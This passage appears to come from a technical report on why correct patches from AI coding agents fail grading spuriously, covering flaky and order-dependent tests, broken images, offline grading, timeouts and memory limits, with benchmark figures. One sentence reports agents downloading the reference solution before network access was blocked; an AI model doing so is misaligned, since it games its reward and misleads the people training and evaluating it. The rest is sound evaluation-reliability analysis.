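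Two tools from 2019 automate the detection and repair of order-dependent tests. iDFlakies runs a suite in many random orders and, when an order produces a failure, runs that order again up to two times. If the failure recurs, the order is probably the cause. If it disappears, the cause is probably something else, and the tool can't tell these other causes apart, as Gruber and colleagues note. iFixFlakies starts from a known order-dependent test and builds a repair from code in other tests. In the calendar example, `test_layout` needs a line that sets `week_start` to "Sunday", and `test_change` already contains that line.

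### What changes the order during grading

To save time, a grading program may run only the tests that matter for a task. If it selects `test_layout` but leaves out `test_change`, `test_layout` fails for every patch. Grading the gold patch with the same selection would reveal the problem. But if the benchmark's developers listed the passing tests from a full run of the suite and then graded with that selection, every correct patch would score zero.

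Running tests in parallel has a similar effect. If the test runner splits the suite between two worker processes, each has its own copy of `week_start`, and `test_layout` may run in a different process from `test_change`. Shared files and ports are worse, because two workers can use them at the same time. Parry describes selecting, reordering and parallelizing tests as unsound for any suite with order-dependent tests.

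Some test programs also change the order on their own. Jest, the most popular test framework for JavaScript, runs test files in parallel by default and schedules them by their past running times and failures, or by file size if it has no such record. A new container and one already used to grade a few patches may therefore run the same files in different orders. This did no harm in the sample of 81 projects, because none of the 55 dependencies that Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found were between tests in different files. Upgrades can also change the order. For example, the move from Java 6 to Java 7 changed the order in which the JUnit framework found the tests in a class.

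New tests are another cause. Luo and colleagues looked at 23 tests that were stable when first written and became flaky later, and one of the two main reasons was that someone had added a test that interfered with them. Grading adds hidden tests after the model has finished, and the model may have added tests of its own. Suppose the model adds a file called `test_a_leap.py`, which runs first because of its name. If the tests in that file change `week_start` and never restore it, the patch causes the failures that follow. But if the file only pushes existing tests into a different order or onto a different worker, and this exposes an old dependency, the resulting failure is spurious. It will also recur in every run, and the gold patch won't reproduce it because the gold patch doesn't contain that file.

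This persistence is typical. All 55 JavaScript tests failed in all ten reruns of the order that exposed them. An order-dependent test looks random only if the order changes between runs.

### How common flaky tests are

Published figures for flakiness range from under 1% to 16%, largely because they are percentages of different things. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (Rasheed, Tahir and colleagues, 2022) collects several of the figures from industry. In the table, a build is an automatic run that compiles a project and tests it.

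| Share of | Figure | Software | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 0.86% of 876,186 | Python packages | Gruber and colleagues |
| Tests | about 16% | Google | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Projects | 4.5% of 22,352 | Python packages | Gruber and colleagues |
| Test failures | 4.56% of 1.6 million a day | Google | Luo and colleagues |
| Failed builds | 13% | Open-source projects | Rasheed and colleagues |
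| Commits | 9%, in 2020 | GitHub | Rasheed and colleagues |

The two Google figures are compatible. A test counts as flaky even if it fails only once a year, so 16% of tests can be flaky while most of the failures on a given day come from real bugs. The gap between Google's 16% and the 0.86% in Python is harder to interpret, because the projects and the number of runs both differ. A test that fails once in 2,000 runs has only an 18% chance of failing at least once in 400, so the Python study would have missed most such tests.

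Averages over projects can also mislead, because flaky tests are concentrated in a few projects. The 7,571 flaky Python tests came from 1,006 projects, an average of about 7.5 each, and the researchers detected none in the other 95.5% of projects. Projects labeled stable by their developers had flaky tests somewhat more often than early-stage ones (5.3% against 3.4%), probably because they have more tests. The large, mature projects in SWE-bench should also have flaky tests more often for the same reason.

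The spurious-failure rate f is the share of *correct* patches that fail by accident, and none of these figures measures it. The closest is the share of failures that are flaky, but that also depends on how many patches are wrong. Suppose f is 6% and wrong patches always fail. If 50 of 100 patches are correct, we expect 3 spurious failures and 50 genuine ones, so about 6% of failures are spurious. If 90 are correct, we expect 5.4 spurious failures and 10 genuine ones, so about 35% are spurious. A developer therefore can't apply Google's 4.56% to a coding model without knowing how often the model is right.

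Calculating f requires the failure rate per run, which industrial studies seldom give. The newest, the SAP HANA study, has reports from 2023 to 2025, but it covers only flaky tests that someone had already repaired and doesn't give failures per run. Open-source data is better for this purpose. In one dataset, researchers ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each. Two tests in Apache Ambari, a program for managing clusters of computers, failed in eight of those runs, or one in 1,250.

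Repository tasks may also contain more flaky tests than the current version of a project, because a task uses an old version, including any flaky tests that the maintainers have since repaired. In the Apache sample, 126 of the 161 tests had been flaky since they were first written, and developers took an average of 388 days to repair one.

### Small rates in a large suite

One failure in 1,250 runs sounds harmless. But a verdict depends on every test in the suite. If test i fails by accident with probability rᵢ, and the tests are independent, then

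f = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If 200 tests each fail once in 2,000 runs, about 9.5% of gradings of a correct patch fail spuriously (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). A developer who ran any one of these tests 100 times would probably never see it fail. With the 300 tests of the date library, the rate rises to 13.9%.

When the failure rates are small, f is close to their sum, so one test that fails often can add as much to f as hundreds that rarely fail. The card-shuffling test, which fails once in 52 runs, adds about as much as 38 tests that fail once in 2,000. The sum can also be noticeable in a suite with no known flaky tests, because its developers may have run it too few times to see the rare failures.

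The example assumes that all 200 tests are slightly flaky, which is probably untrue of most suites. If only 0.86% of tests were flaky, as in the Python sample, a suite of 200 would contain fewer than two flaky tests. If each failed at the same rate as in the example, f would be below 0.1%.

### Failures that occur together

The formula also assumes that the tests fail independently. Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, checked this on the dataset of 10,000 runs per project, which contains 810 flaky tests in 22 of the 24 projects. For each pair of flaky tests within a project, they compared the sets of runs in which the two had failed, A and B, using the Jaccard distance:

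J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The distance is 0 if two tests always fail in the same runs and 1 if they never fail in the same run. If one test fails in runs 3, 40 and 77, and another fails in runs 3, 40, 77 and 90, the distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. The researchers then grouped tests with small distances into clusters, and accepted the result for a project only if the clusters were clearly separate.

Of the 810 tests, 606 (75%) belonged to one of 45 clusters of tests that tended to fail in the same runs. The clusters averaged 13.5 tests each. The two Ambari tests belonged to the same cluster and failed in exactly the same eight runs, each time because a connection was refused. If they had failed independently at that rate, the expected number of shared failures in 10,000 runs would have been 0.0064.

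Network problems were the most common cause, contributing to 25 of the 45 clusters. Another 14 involved an outside service or library, such as a web server that occasionally returned errors. One such fault affects every test that needs the connection or service, whatever the test is meant to check. In SAP HANA, 127 of the 559 reports concerned more than one test, and among those the most common cause was concurrency, at 35%. Berndt and colleagues warn that their reports probably underrepresent faults in the test infrastructure, since developers mostly file problems they can fix themselves.

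The 75% is an average over projects that vary widely. Twelve of the 22 projects had no clusters, while four (Alluxio, HBase, Spring Boot and OkHttp) contained 476 of the 606 clustered tests. In Alluxio, a single cluster held 113 of the 116 flaky tests. All the data comes from Java projects. It still shows that assuming flaky tests fail independently is a poor default, particularly for suites that use the network.

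When tests fail together, the same failure rates per test produce fewer failed gradings. If all 200 tests always failed in the same runs, f would be 0.05%, the rate of a single test. If no two ever failed in the same run, f would be 10%, so the 9.5% from the independence formula is close to the worst case. If 150 of the tests formed 11 clusters that each failed as a unit, and the other 50 failed separately, there would be 61 independent sources of failure, and f would be 1 − 0.9995⁶¹, or 3.0%. A developer who wants to know f should therefore count how often the suite fails on a correct patch, instead of adding up the rates of individual tests.

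Clustered failures also look much more like the result of a patch that has broken something. With independent tests, a spurious failure nearly always involves a single test, and someone reading the log might guess that it was an accident. In the clustered example, the average is 3.3 failing tests, and when a cluster fails, 13 or 14 tests fail at once, possibly in several files.

Failures can also cluster in time. Gruber and colleagues divided their 200 fixed-order runs into ten blocks of 20. Each block ran without interruption on one machine, with several hours between blocks. For the 28% of flaky tests that they attributed to infrastructure, the result changed only between blocks. If eight attempts at the leap-year task reach a grading machine during a period of infrastructure failure, every correct patch among them can fail for the same reason.

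## Broken images, missing dependencies and lost network access

A network outage is temporary, but other faults in the environment last until someone repairs them, and even a correct patch fails every time until then. For example, if the leap-year task's container lacks the package that supplies time-zone data, all eight attempts in a training group fail however good the patches are, and so do the next eight.

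### How a working container stops working

A container starts from an *image*, a stored snapshot of an operating system's files, the project and its packages. A program builds the image from a recipe. For the date library, it might read:

```
start from python:3.9
install pytest and tzdata
install the project from /testbed, in editable mode
```

Building this image today and again next year may produce two different environments. The second line installs packages without specifying their versions (such packages are *unpinned*), so the build takes the newest ones available. If the newest version of pytest, the program that runs the tests, no longer has a feature that the old tests use, the tests stop with errors. Pinning both packages to exact versions helps, but each may depend on other packages that also need pinning.

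The name `python:3.9` in the first line is a tag, a label that the publisher can move to a newer image. A *digest*, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, always identifies the same image. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that creates containers for training coding agents at Amazon. In some early benchmark runs, the service couldn't create containers because a base image that was not pinned to a digest had expired from the registry (the server that stores images). The team rebuilt the image and pinned it by digest. They also made the registry keep images for longer, because a pinned image can expire too.

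Developers can avoid rebuilding by storing a finished image for each task. According to Ding and colleagues, SWE-rebench V2, a large collection of tasks in many programming languages, comes with prebuilt environments. But even an unchanged image can stop working. Some tests download a file or contact a website, and they fail once the file moves or the site closes. Certificates, the digital documents that prove a server's identity, cause a similar problem because they expire. If the date library's tests start a small web server with a certificate stored in the repository, they can pass for years and then always fail after the certificate's end date.

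Settings on the grading machine can also break the tests. *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (Centre for Software Excellence, 2026) describes running SWE-bench on a corporate network where programs reach the internet through a proxy server. The researchers had to set the proxy's address in each container's environment variables. Several of the benchmark's projects couldn't handle these variables, and their tests failed.

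The recipe's third line, the editable install, caused another problem for the same researchers. In editable mode, Python loads the project's code from `/testbed`, so edits there take effect at once. But the agent scaffold they used, OpenHands, copied the files to `/workspace` and didn't reinstall the project from there, so the model edited one copy while the tests ran the other. With this fault, a correct leap-year patch passes all 298 pass-to-pass tests and fails the two new ones, as if the model had changed nothing.

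A container can also carry damage over from one patch to the next. Some training programs save time by grading several patches in the same container and resetting the repository in between. According to Yan and colleagues, the usual reset commands don't restore everything outside the repository, such as installed packages. They tested this with 787 gradings on 86 tasks, some in containers where they had deliberately left changes behind. A plain reset led to 64 wrong results, and there were none when their program compared the container with a record of its original state and repaired or replaced it. The researchers planted most of the damage, so we can't infer from these errors how often the problem occurs by itself.

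### The gold-patch control

Developers can catch many of these faults by applying the gold patch in a new container and running the usual tests with the usual grading program. The gold patch passed these tests when the task was made, so a failure now almost certainly comes from the environment or a flaky test.

Repeating the control separates persistent failures from intermittent ones. If m is the average share of gold patches that pass in a run, and z is the share of tasks whose gold patch never passes, the total loss splits into two parts:

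1 − m = z + (1 − m − z)

The persistent part is z, and the rest is intermittent. With only a few runs, a test that fails nearly every time can be counted in z.

The opposite control is to grade an empty patch, which should always fail. Yan and colleagues require the gold patch to pass twice and the empty patch to fail twice before they use a task for training. This takes 0.06 to 0.14 container-hours per task, or 30 to 70 container-hours for 500 tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, the check found two Django tasks whose official tests pass with an empty patch.

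A control is informative only if it runs under the same conditions as the real grading. In one of the Amazon team's checks, six containers were labeled as having no internet access, but all of them could reach it because the software that set the label hadn't installed the block. A gold patch that passed there could still have failed in offline grading. The team's software now installs the block before it applies the label, and a small program in each container compares the actual settings with the declared ones.

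The gold-patch control can also miss failures in patch extraction, because it usually applies a stored patch, whereas a model's patch has to be extracted from the container where the model worked. Some images contain files that already differ from the repository's official version. If those differences end up in the extracted patch, they can prevent it from applying to a new copy. In a 20-step training run on 23 tasks, 165 of 640 patches applied only after Yan and colleagues' grading program undid such differences. All 165 came from six tasks, on which 72 of 168 patches passed after the repair. Without it, at least 69 of the run's 383 passing patches, or 18%, would have scored zero.

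### What the control shows on SWE-bench Verified

At the Centre for Software Excellence, 454 of the 500 gold patches passed at first. When the researchers downloaded the official images again, 481 passed. They suspect that their first image builds caused the 27 failures that disappeared. The remaining 19 came from three known faults in Astropy tasks, flaky tests and the corporate network.

They then moved to a clean setup outside that network and ran every gold patch ten times. The patch always passed on 491 tasks, passed nine times on two, and never passed on seven. The average pass rate is (491 + 2 × 0.9) / 500 = 98.56%, so a run loses 7.2 tasks on average, and seven of those (97%) are the tasks that never pass. The other 493 tasks failed only twice in 4,930 gradings (0.04%), so rerunning failed tests would recover almost nothing in this setup.

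The result is reassuring about flaky tests, though ten runs would miss most of those that fail only rarely. The figures also come from gold patches, which may strain an environment less than model-written patches do.

Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the conditions on purpose. They graded each of the 500 gold patches 36 times, 32 of them in a planned set of combinations that varied eight settings:

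- network access
- two limits on processor use
- the memory limit
- the size of shared memory
- the user account
- the time zone
- the seed for Python's hash values

The gold patch passed throughout on 481 tasks. The results of 11 tasks depended on network access and those of four on the processor limits. None of these 15 depended on the time zone or the hash seed. Two more tasks failed consistently because of a fault in the image, and only two were flaky. A developer with these images could remove most of the failures by turning on the network, though that would also let the model look up solutions.

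Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that Epoch turns the network off and leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its infrastructure. Typically, the tests need the network or the project version conflicts with the packages the task specifies. At least one run elsewhere had solved 11 of the 16, so most can be passed in a suitable environment. OpenAI similarly used only 477 tasks to test GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500.

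Leaving out 16 tasks has little effect on a benchmark score. Epoch calculated that it would change GPT-5 mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. In training, however, keeping a task that no patch can pass is harmful, because every correct patch for it earns a zero.

In 2024, *Large Language Monkeys* found inconsistent test results on 34 tasks, or 11% of SWE-bench Lite, compared with two tasks in 500 in each of the newer studies. The newer studies graded only gold patches, but that explains little of the gap, since most of the 34 tasks were inconsistent on the gold patch too. Epoch notes that the benchmark's developers have fixed many environment problems since its release, so the 11% is a poor guide to the current images.

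Recent evidence also suggests that model-written patches rarely get inconsistent verdicts in a well-kept environment. During training on 86 tasks that had passed their controls, Yan and colleagues graded 2,103 patches twice, each time in a new container, and the two verdicts always agreed. If the pairs were independent, the true disagreement rate is unlikely to be above about 0.14%. There could still be persistent faults, because a patch that fails twice for lack of a package also gets matching verdicts.

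### FeatBench before and after repairs

FeatBench has 156 tasks, each to add a new feature to one of 25 Python projects. When the Centre for Software Excellence ran the benchmark's gold patches five times with the original grading program and official images, an average of only 37.31% passed. About a third of the tasks come from Conan, a package manager for C and C++, and these failed every time, apparently because of the configuration of CMake, a program used to build software. Some of the tasks that now failed had passed in the benchmark's own published results, so the researchers suspect that something in the original environment had changed.

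| Benchmark and setup | Tasks | Average share of gold patches that pass |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, first images | 500 | 90.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fresh images | 500 | 96.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, clean network | 500 | 98.56% |
| FeatBench, original grading program | 156 | 37.31% |
| FeatBench, first repairs | 156 | 83.33% |
| FeatBench, new grading platform | 156 | 95.19% |
| FeatBench, new platform and revised tasks | 155 | 99.81% |

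The first repairs, mostly to packages, raised the average to 83.33%. GPT-5's score on the benchmark also rose, from 21.8% (34 tasks) to 41.0% (64 tasks). The model made new attempts, so chance may explain some of the increase, but probably not a near doubling. Anyone comparing the two scores without checking the gold patches might have concluded that GPT-5 had become much better at programming.

The remaining failures were largely intermittent. In 20 further runs with these repairs, only 66 tasks (42.3%) passed every time. If the remaining faults had all been persistent, this share would have been about 83%, the same as the average pass rate. The researchers also tried keeping only the 112 tasks that had passed all five earlier runs, but these averaged 98.66% in eight new runs, so some still failed.

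To fix the rest, the team moved to Harbor, a platform that manages containers and their resources. They ran whole test files instead of individual tests, separated tests that interfered with one another, installed missing packages and adjusted each task's memory. After these changes, 95.19% of gold patches passed across all 156 original tasks.

The 99.81%, which corresponds to three failures in 1,550 gradings, is for a revised version without one of the tasks and 0.2% of the tests. The fair comparison for the same tasks is therefore 37.31% against 95.19%. Removing a single task can add only about 0.6 points, so most of the rise from 95.19% to 99.81% probably came from removing those few tests.

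### Old patches on new machines

The gold patch is only one solution per task. To see whether verdicts also stay the same for patches written by models, Ding and colleagues regraded 1,929 archived evaluations on SWE-bench Verified tasks. The evaluations came from the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting agent mentioned earlier. They graded each patch without network access, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor.

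The verdict changed between runs for only two of the 1,929 patches, both on the same task from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. The 23 patches for which every new verdict contradicted the archived one came from four tasks. Nine were on two Sphinx tasks whose tests fetch a web page, which is impossible offline. Seven were on an Astropy task where someone had since removed a test from the required list, so the cause was a change in the tests, not the environment.

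The last seven were on a Django task. The archive recorded them as failures, but the patches passed all 42 runs on the researchers' first machine. A coauthor then repeated the experiment on a second machine, where the same patches failed all 42 runs with database errors that matched the archived ones. The researchers don't know what differed between the machines. Like the platform-specific failures at Mozilla, this one would look random to anyone who used both machines. The passes are also little evidence that the patches work, because Yan and colleagues found that this task is one of two Django tasks whose official tests accept an empty patch.

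The team also compared the old images with rebuilt ones from October 2026. They took the majority of three runs as each result, and 16 of the 1,929 results (0.83%) changed on the new images. Eight of these were for Astropy patches that failed every run on the old images and passed every run on the new ones. The old images used pytest 7.4.0 and the new ones used 7.1.2, and the old logs contained errors from the test suite. The pytest version is the most likely cause, but the researchers didn't change it alone, so they can't be sure. The other eight results involved tests that were sensitive to timing or already unstable.

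None of these changes altered the archive's main conclusions. The best version of the agent had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so a few wrong verdicts couldn't reverse their order. But even a few wrong verdicts affect a reward for stated confidence, because training uses each verdict separately. The evidence is narrow, since all 1,929 patches were for Django, Sphinx or Astropy.

### Grading without a network

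Developers have good reasons to cut off network access despite these failures. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system from Huawei, reports that agents downloaded the reference solution in 1.9% of cases before the team blocked access. Tests that depend on outside servers can also give different results when those servers change.

In their main experiment, Ding and colleagues tested whether patches accepted by the official grading on SWE-bench Pro would still pass when graded offline. They obtained 281 accepted patches with complete controls from 120 tasks. In their setup, the offline option didn't change the test conditions for the 222 patches in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so only the 59 Go patches, from 25 tasks, could show an effect. All 59 passed offline.

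With no failures in 59 patches, the study's upper limit on the failure rate is 4.95% at 95% confidence, assuming that patches fail independently. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − 0.0495)⁵⁹, or about 5%. But patches for the same task aren't fully independent, because they often need the same packages. If the 25 tasks are treated as the independent units instead, up to 11.3% of tasks could contain a patch that fails offline. The researchers had set out to test for a loss of 3%, which would have taken 99 independent patches without a failure to rule out. They calculated these limits after seeing the results.

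The experiment counted a task only if its gold patch passed offline, so it also left out the cases where offline grading does the most obvious harm. Across the main sample and a follow-up, the gold patch passed with the network and failed without it on five of the 91 Go tasks (5.5%). Offline grading probably fails most correct patches on such tasks. The follow-up was meant to provide more evidence on model patches, but the researchers declared it inconclusive because one gold patch crashed during a run with its packages available.

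Developers can make offline grading work by storing the necessary packages in the image, but they have to decide which ones. For Go projects, LEGO-RL's tools apply the gold patch and then download everything listed in the project's dependency and checksum files. The stored packages are enough for the gold patch, but perhaps not for a correct patch that uses a different version of a library.

To test whether this happens, Ding and colleagues reconstructed the method and chose 11 tasks whose gold patches change a library version. The gold patches failed on eight of these tasks under the plain offline option but passed on all 11 with the stored packages. They then graded 15 accepted model-written patches for seven of the tasks. Six of these, including the three Flipt patches described earlier, failed every run, then passed every run once their own libraries were available. The six patches covered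 three tasks and came from four models.

These were the hand-picked tasks, so six in 15 doesn't show how common the problem is. The main sample and follow-up, which weren't picked that way, contained five similar tasks and no such rejections. "Accepted" means only that the official tests passed, so some of the six patches could be incorrect. But the experiment proves that other patches can persistently fail for spurious reasons even when gold patches get a perfect result, 11 out of 11. To catch these failures, a developer has to grade several different solutions to each task.

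### Failure rates in training

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified have had years of repairs. Training collections are usually larger, and many are built automatically, so we might expect them to have more faults. The best direct comparison comes from Yan and colleagues, who also graded the gold patches of 2,401 tasks from SWE-Gym, a training collection. For 115 of these tasks (4.8%), the result depended on the test conditions, compared with 15 of 500 (3.0%) in SWE-bench Verified. Another seven SWE-Gym tasks gave different results under the same conditions, so here too the environment affected many more tasks than flaky tests did.

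Du and colleagues started with 36,884 candidate tasks and kept 22,806 after simple checks. They then removed another 1,125, or about 5% of those kept, because the project wouldn't build or the tests couldn't grade reliably. In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading program itself applied the gold patch. Such a program can pass a model that has done nothing, which raises the spurious-pass rate g instead of f. They also found graders that needed the network and projects that were only partly built, but they give no rates for these.

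Du and colleagues then selected tasks by difficulty, having a model try each task four times and keeping only those it solved one, two or three times. The model can't solve a task whose image is broken, so this rule removes most persistent faults. But it can also favour flaky tests. If the model always writes a correct patch and the tests are reliable, it succeeds four times and the task is dropped. If the tests fail by accident 20% of the time, all four attempts pass with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the task stays in the training set 59% of the time. They didn't measure this effect, but a developer who selects tasks this way should check for it by grading the gold patch repeatedly.

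Some training teams report how often whole attempts fail. LEGO-RL excluded 2.4% of attempts with the scaffold OpenHands, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code because of infrastructure failures. With OpenCode, most of these failures happened during environment setup, and with Claude Code most were timeouts. All three scaffolds used the same container system, so the scaffold affects the failure rate too.

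The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the highest figure. In an audited sample of early attempts, about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. The developers first blamed their learning algorithm for slow progress and frequent crashes in training, and spent considerable effort adjusting it. After they repaired the sandbox, the error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

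Many of the faults behind that 16% may have occurred while the agent was still working, so the figure isn't a spurious-failure rate. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with blank output for about 40 steps. An agent in that position may well submit a wrong patch, and a failing verdict on that patch is accurate. A more relevant figure in the report is the 6–7% of samples in which the grading program read the wrong environment variables and gave a corrupted result. The developers say this effectively reversed the reward, so it could have produced both spurious failures and spurious passes. They reduced the share of affected samples to below 1%.

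DeepSeek's reports describe similar problems but don't give a rate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) mentions millions of containers running at once and agents that often crash their environment by accident. Ding and colleagues cite Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, for the point that outages can corrupt rewards.

Whether an outage corrupts the reward depends on how the training program records it. In one of Amazon's four sets of training runs, only 69.5% of attempts to start an agent obtained a container. Most of the failed attempts were in 12 of the 39 runs, and in the other 27, 99.7% of attempts succeeded. The missing containers didn't necessarily produce false failures, because the program retries the infrastructure errors it detects instead of scoring them as zero.

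Du and colleagues describe a case without this separation. In one run, only 60 of 172 validation attempts reached the tests, because the tasks hadn't been set up properly, and the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150, as if the model had suddenly become worse. If those 60 had passed at the earlier rate and the rest had counted as zero, the score would have been 0.19, so the missing attempts can account for most of the fall. In a comparison of four training sets, the system also gave a zero to each validation task lost to a scaffold failure. Leaving those tasks out changed the scores by between 0.6 and 5.2 percentage points.

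## Timeouts and memory limits

Timeouts caused most of the infrastructure failures that Du and colleagues saw with Claude Code, and they are hard to interpret. Suppose the grading program stops the date library's test suite at its 60-minute limit and records v = 0. The log breaks off at the same point whether the patch contains an endless loop, the patch is correct but slow, another job took most of the machine's processor time, or a test was waiting for a download that would never finish.

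Sometimes a second run settles the matter. In an example from Chromium in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, a printing test timed out after 31 seconds and then passed in 15 seconds on the same code. When a second run also times out, other measurements can narrow down the cause. The table assumes a suite that normally keeps one processor busy:

| Cause | Processor time used in 60 minutes | Rerun on an idle machine | Rerun with a longer limit |
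|---|---|---|---|
| Endless loop in the patch | About 60 minutes | Times out | Times out |
| Correct but slow patch | About 60 minutes | Times out | Passes |
| Busy machine | Well under 60 minutes | Passes | Usually passes |
| Hung download | Close to zero | Depends on the server | Usually times out |

Even these measurements leave some doubt, because a patch can introduce a deadlock, in which two threads wait for each other forever, and a deadlock uses as little processor time as a hung download. A slow patch also looks like an endless loop unless the time limit is long enough for it to finish.

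Gruber, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data*, considered running time as a clue to flakiness. They reasoned that a test fails unusually early if it can't reach a server, and unusually late if it waits for a reply until the time limit. Their best predictor used how often a test's result had changed and how much of the code had changed recently, but not running time.

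### The agent's limit and the grading limit

A coding task usually has one time limit for the agent's work and another for the tests. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, sets both limits separately for each task. In version 2.1, the agent gets 600 to 12,000 seconds and the tests get 360 to 12,000, according to *A^2E* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing agents.

If the agent runs out of time, it may not submit a patch or state a confidence, q, for the reward formula to score. An agent that states a confidence at every step, like the one Hathidara trained on a household game, would at least leave its latest estimate. Otherwise the training program needs a rule for the missing value. The obvious rule is to give a reward of zero, but under RLCR that is better than submitting a wrong patch with a stated confidence of 0.9, which earns −0.81. A model that states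 its true chance of success, p, doesn't gain on average from running out of time, because its expected reward for submitting is p², which is never negative. An overconfident model can gain, because its expected reward for submitting can be negative. It is about −0.02 with p = 0.35 and q = 0.73, the averages that Kaddour and colleagues found for GPT-5.2 Codex.

An agent's code can be correct even if the agent runs out of time. *SWE-Master* (2026), which describes a method for training software agents, reports on attempts that hit a limit before the agent submitted anything. When the developers graded the unfinished work, about 24.3% of these attempts had resolved the issue.

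The grading limit applies after the agent has written its patch and stated its confidence, so a timeout leaves only the verdict missing. If the grading program cannot record a missing verdict, it enters a zero, and a correct patch gets the same reward as a wrong one. *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial code such as chip designs, reports that the model was learning from infrastructure failures as if it had caused them. Simulation timeouts were among the faults that could prevent a verdict.

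*PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work with simulated users, has separate timeout rules for three stages. If preparation takes more than two hours, the program records an infrastructure error and no score. If the agent runs out of time, the attempt fails. If the final checks run out of time, the program records an infrastructure error instead of a failure. This protects correct patches when the grading machine is slow, but it also means that a patch isn't marked as failed if its endless loop appears only during the final checks.

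Developers don't always know which limits are in force. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on managing changing workloads, no configuration file set a time limit on grading, so a default applied. The default was visible only in the running times, where 54 trials had ended grading at 10,801 seconds, one second over three hours. All 54 were attempts at the same task, on pricing in energy markets, which suggests a problem with that task or with how agents solve it more than a busy machine.

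Delays can also begin before any test runs. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes problems managing container images that sometimes made sandboxes start and run slowly enough to cause timeouts. If a single time limit covers the whole attempt, a slow start leaves less time for the agent or the tests. Du and colleagues' system avoids this by giving each stage its own limit.

### How a short memory peak kills a container

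The software that runs containers has two settings for a resource such as memory. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount the machine reserves for the container, and the *hard limit* is the most the container may use. A container that reaches its hard limit on processor time runs more slowly, but if a program needs more memory than the hard limit allows, the operating system kills it because it can't continue with less.

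Suppose the date library's container has a guaranteed allocation and a hard limit of 2 GB each. The tests normally use 1.5 GB, but one of them loads a large calendar and needs 2.1 GB for half a second. The system kills the test process, and every unfinished test counts as a failure. With the same guarantee and a hard limit of 6 GB, the peak would probably be harmless. But if several containers peaked together and used up the machine's memory, the system could still kill the process, so the same patch could pass one day and fail another.

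A memory kill can also be mistaken for a timeout. On Linux, a process can end with exit code 137 whether it was forcibly killed for using too much memory or for running too long, so a grading program that stores only the exit code can't distinguish the two.

### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

Anthropic found this problem while running Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster. Its scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task. The cluster used each task's recommended resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, while the leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommendation.

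To measure the effect, the team ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks in six resource settings. These ranged from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit at all. The study, published in February 2026, gives these results:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No detectable change (p = 0.40) |
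| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between strict enforcement and three times the recommended amount, errors fell by 3.7 percentage points. If every run saved from crashing had succeeded, the score would have risen by the same amount. Scores over this range differed by just under 2 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.40). Anthropic says the data supports its explanation that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while trying something that wasn't leading to a correct solution. The p-value doesn't rule out a small gain, so some of the crashed runs may have been promising.

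The 5.8% is the share of all runs that crashed, whereas f is the share of correct patches that fail spuriously. Suppose 58 of 1,000 runs crash, and 500 of the 1,000 would have produced a correct patch. If 10 of the crashed runs are among those 500, crashes cause 2% of the correct work to fail. If all 58 are, crashes cause 11.6% to fail. An error rate can therefore overestimate or underestimate f, although Anthropic's evidence suggests it overestimates f. Even the 2% would include crashes that happened before the agent submitted a patch.

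Above three times the recommended amount, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of the gain. The rest probably came from agents using methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which works with plenty of memory but crashes a small container before the agent has written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library. Only a strict limit makes the task a test of whether a model can find a method that uses little memory.

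The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at each memory limit, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. That is 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts. Anthropic doesn't report a significance test for the difference. It could easily be chance if the attempts were independent, but the scores rose with every increase in memory, and using the same problems throughout makes the comparison more precise.

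Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met this condition and removed almost two-thirds of the errors. In training, a developer could allow more memory during grading than during the agent's work, because extra memory can't change the agent's method once it has submitted its patch. But extra memory can let a wasteful patch pass, so the grading limit should still exclude any patch that a maintainer would reject for its memory use.

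### How Terminal-Bench changed its limits

Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a leading entry from a company called OpenBlock Labs, which had used a 30-minute limit for every task. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, and the change gave the agent more time on 75 tasks and less on three. Terminal-Bench's developers removed the score because "timeouts affect task difficulty". The company reran its agent with the correct limits and regained first place, so its lead hadn't depended on the extra time.

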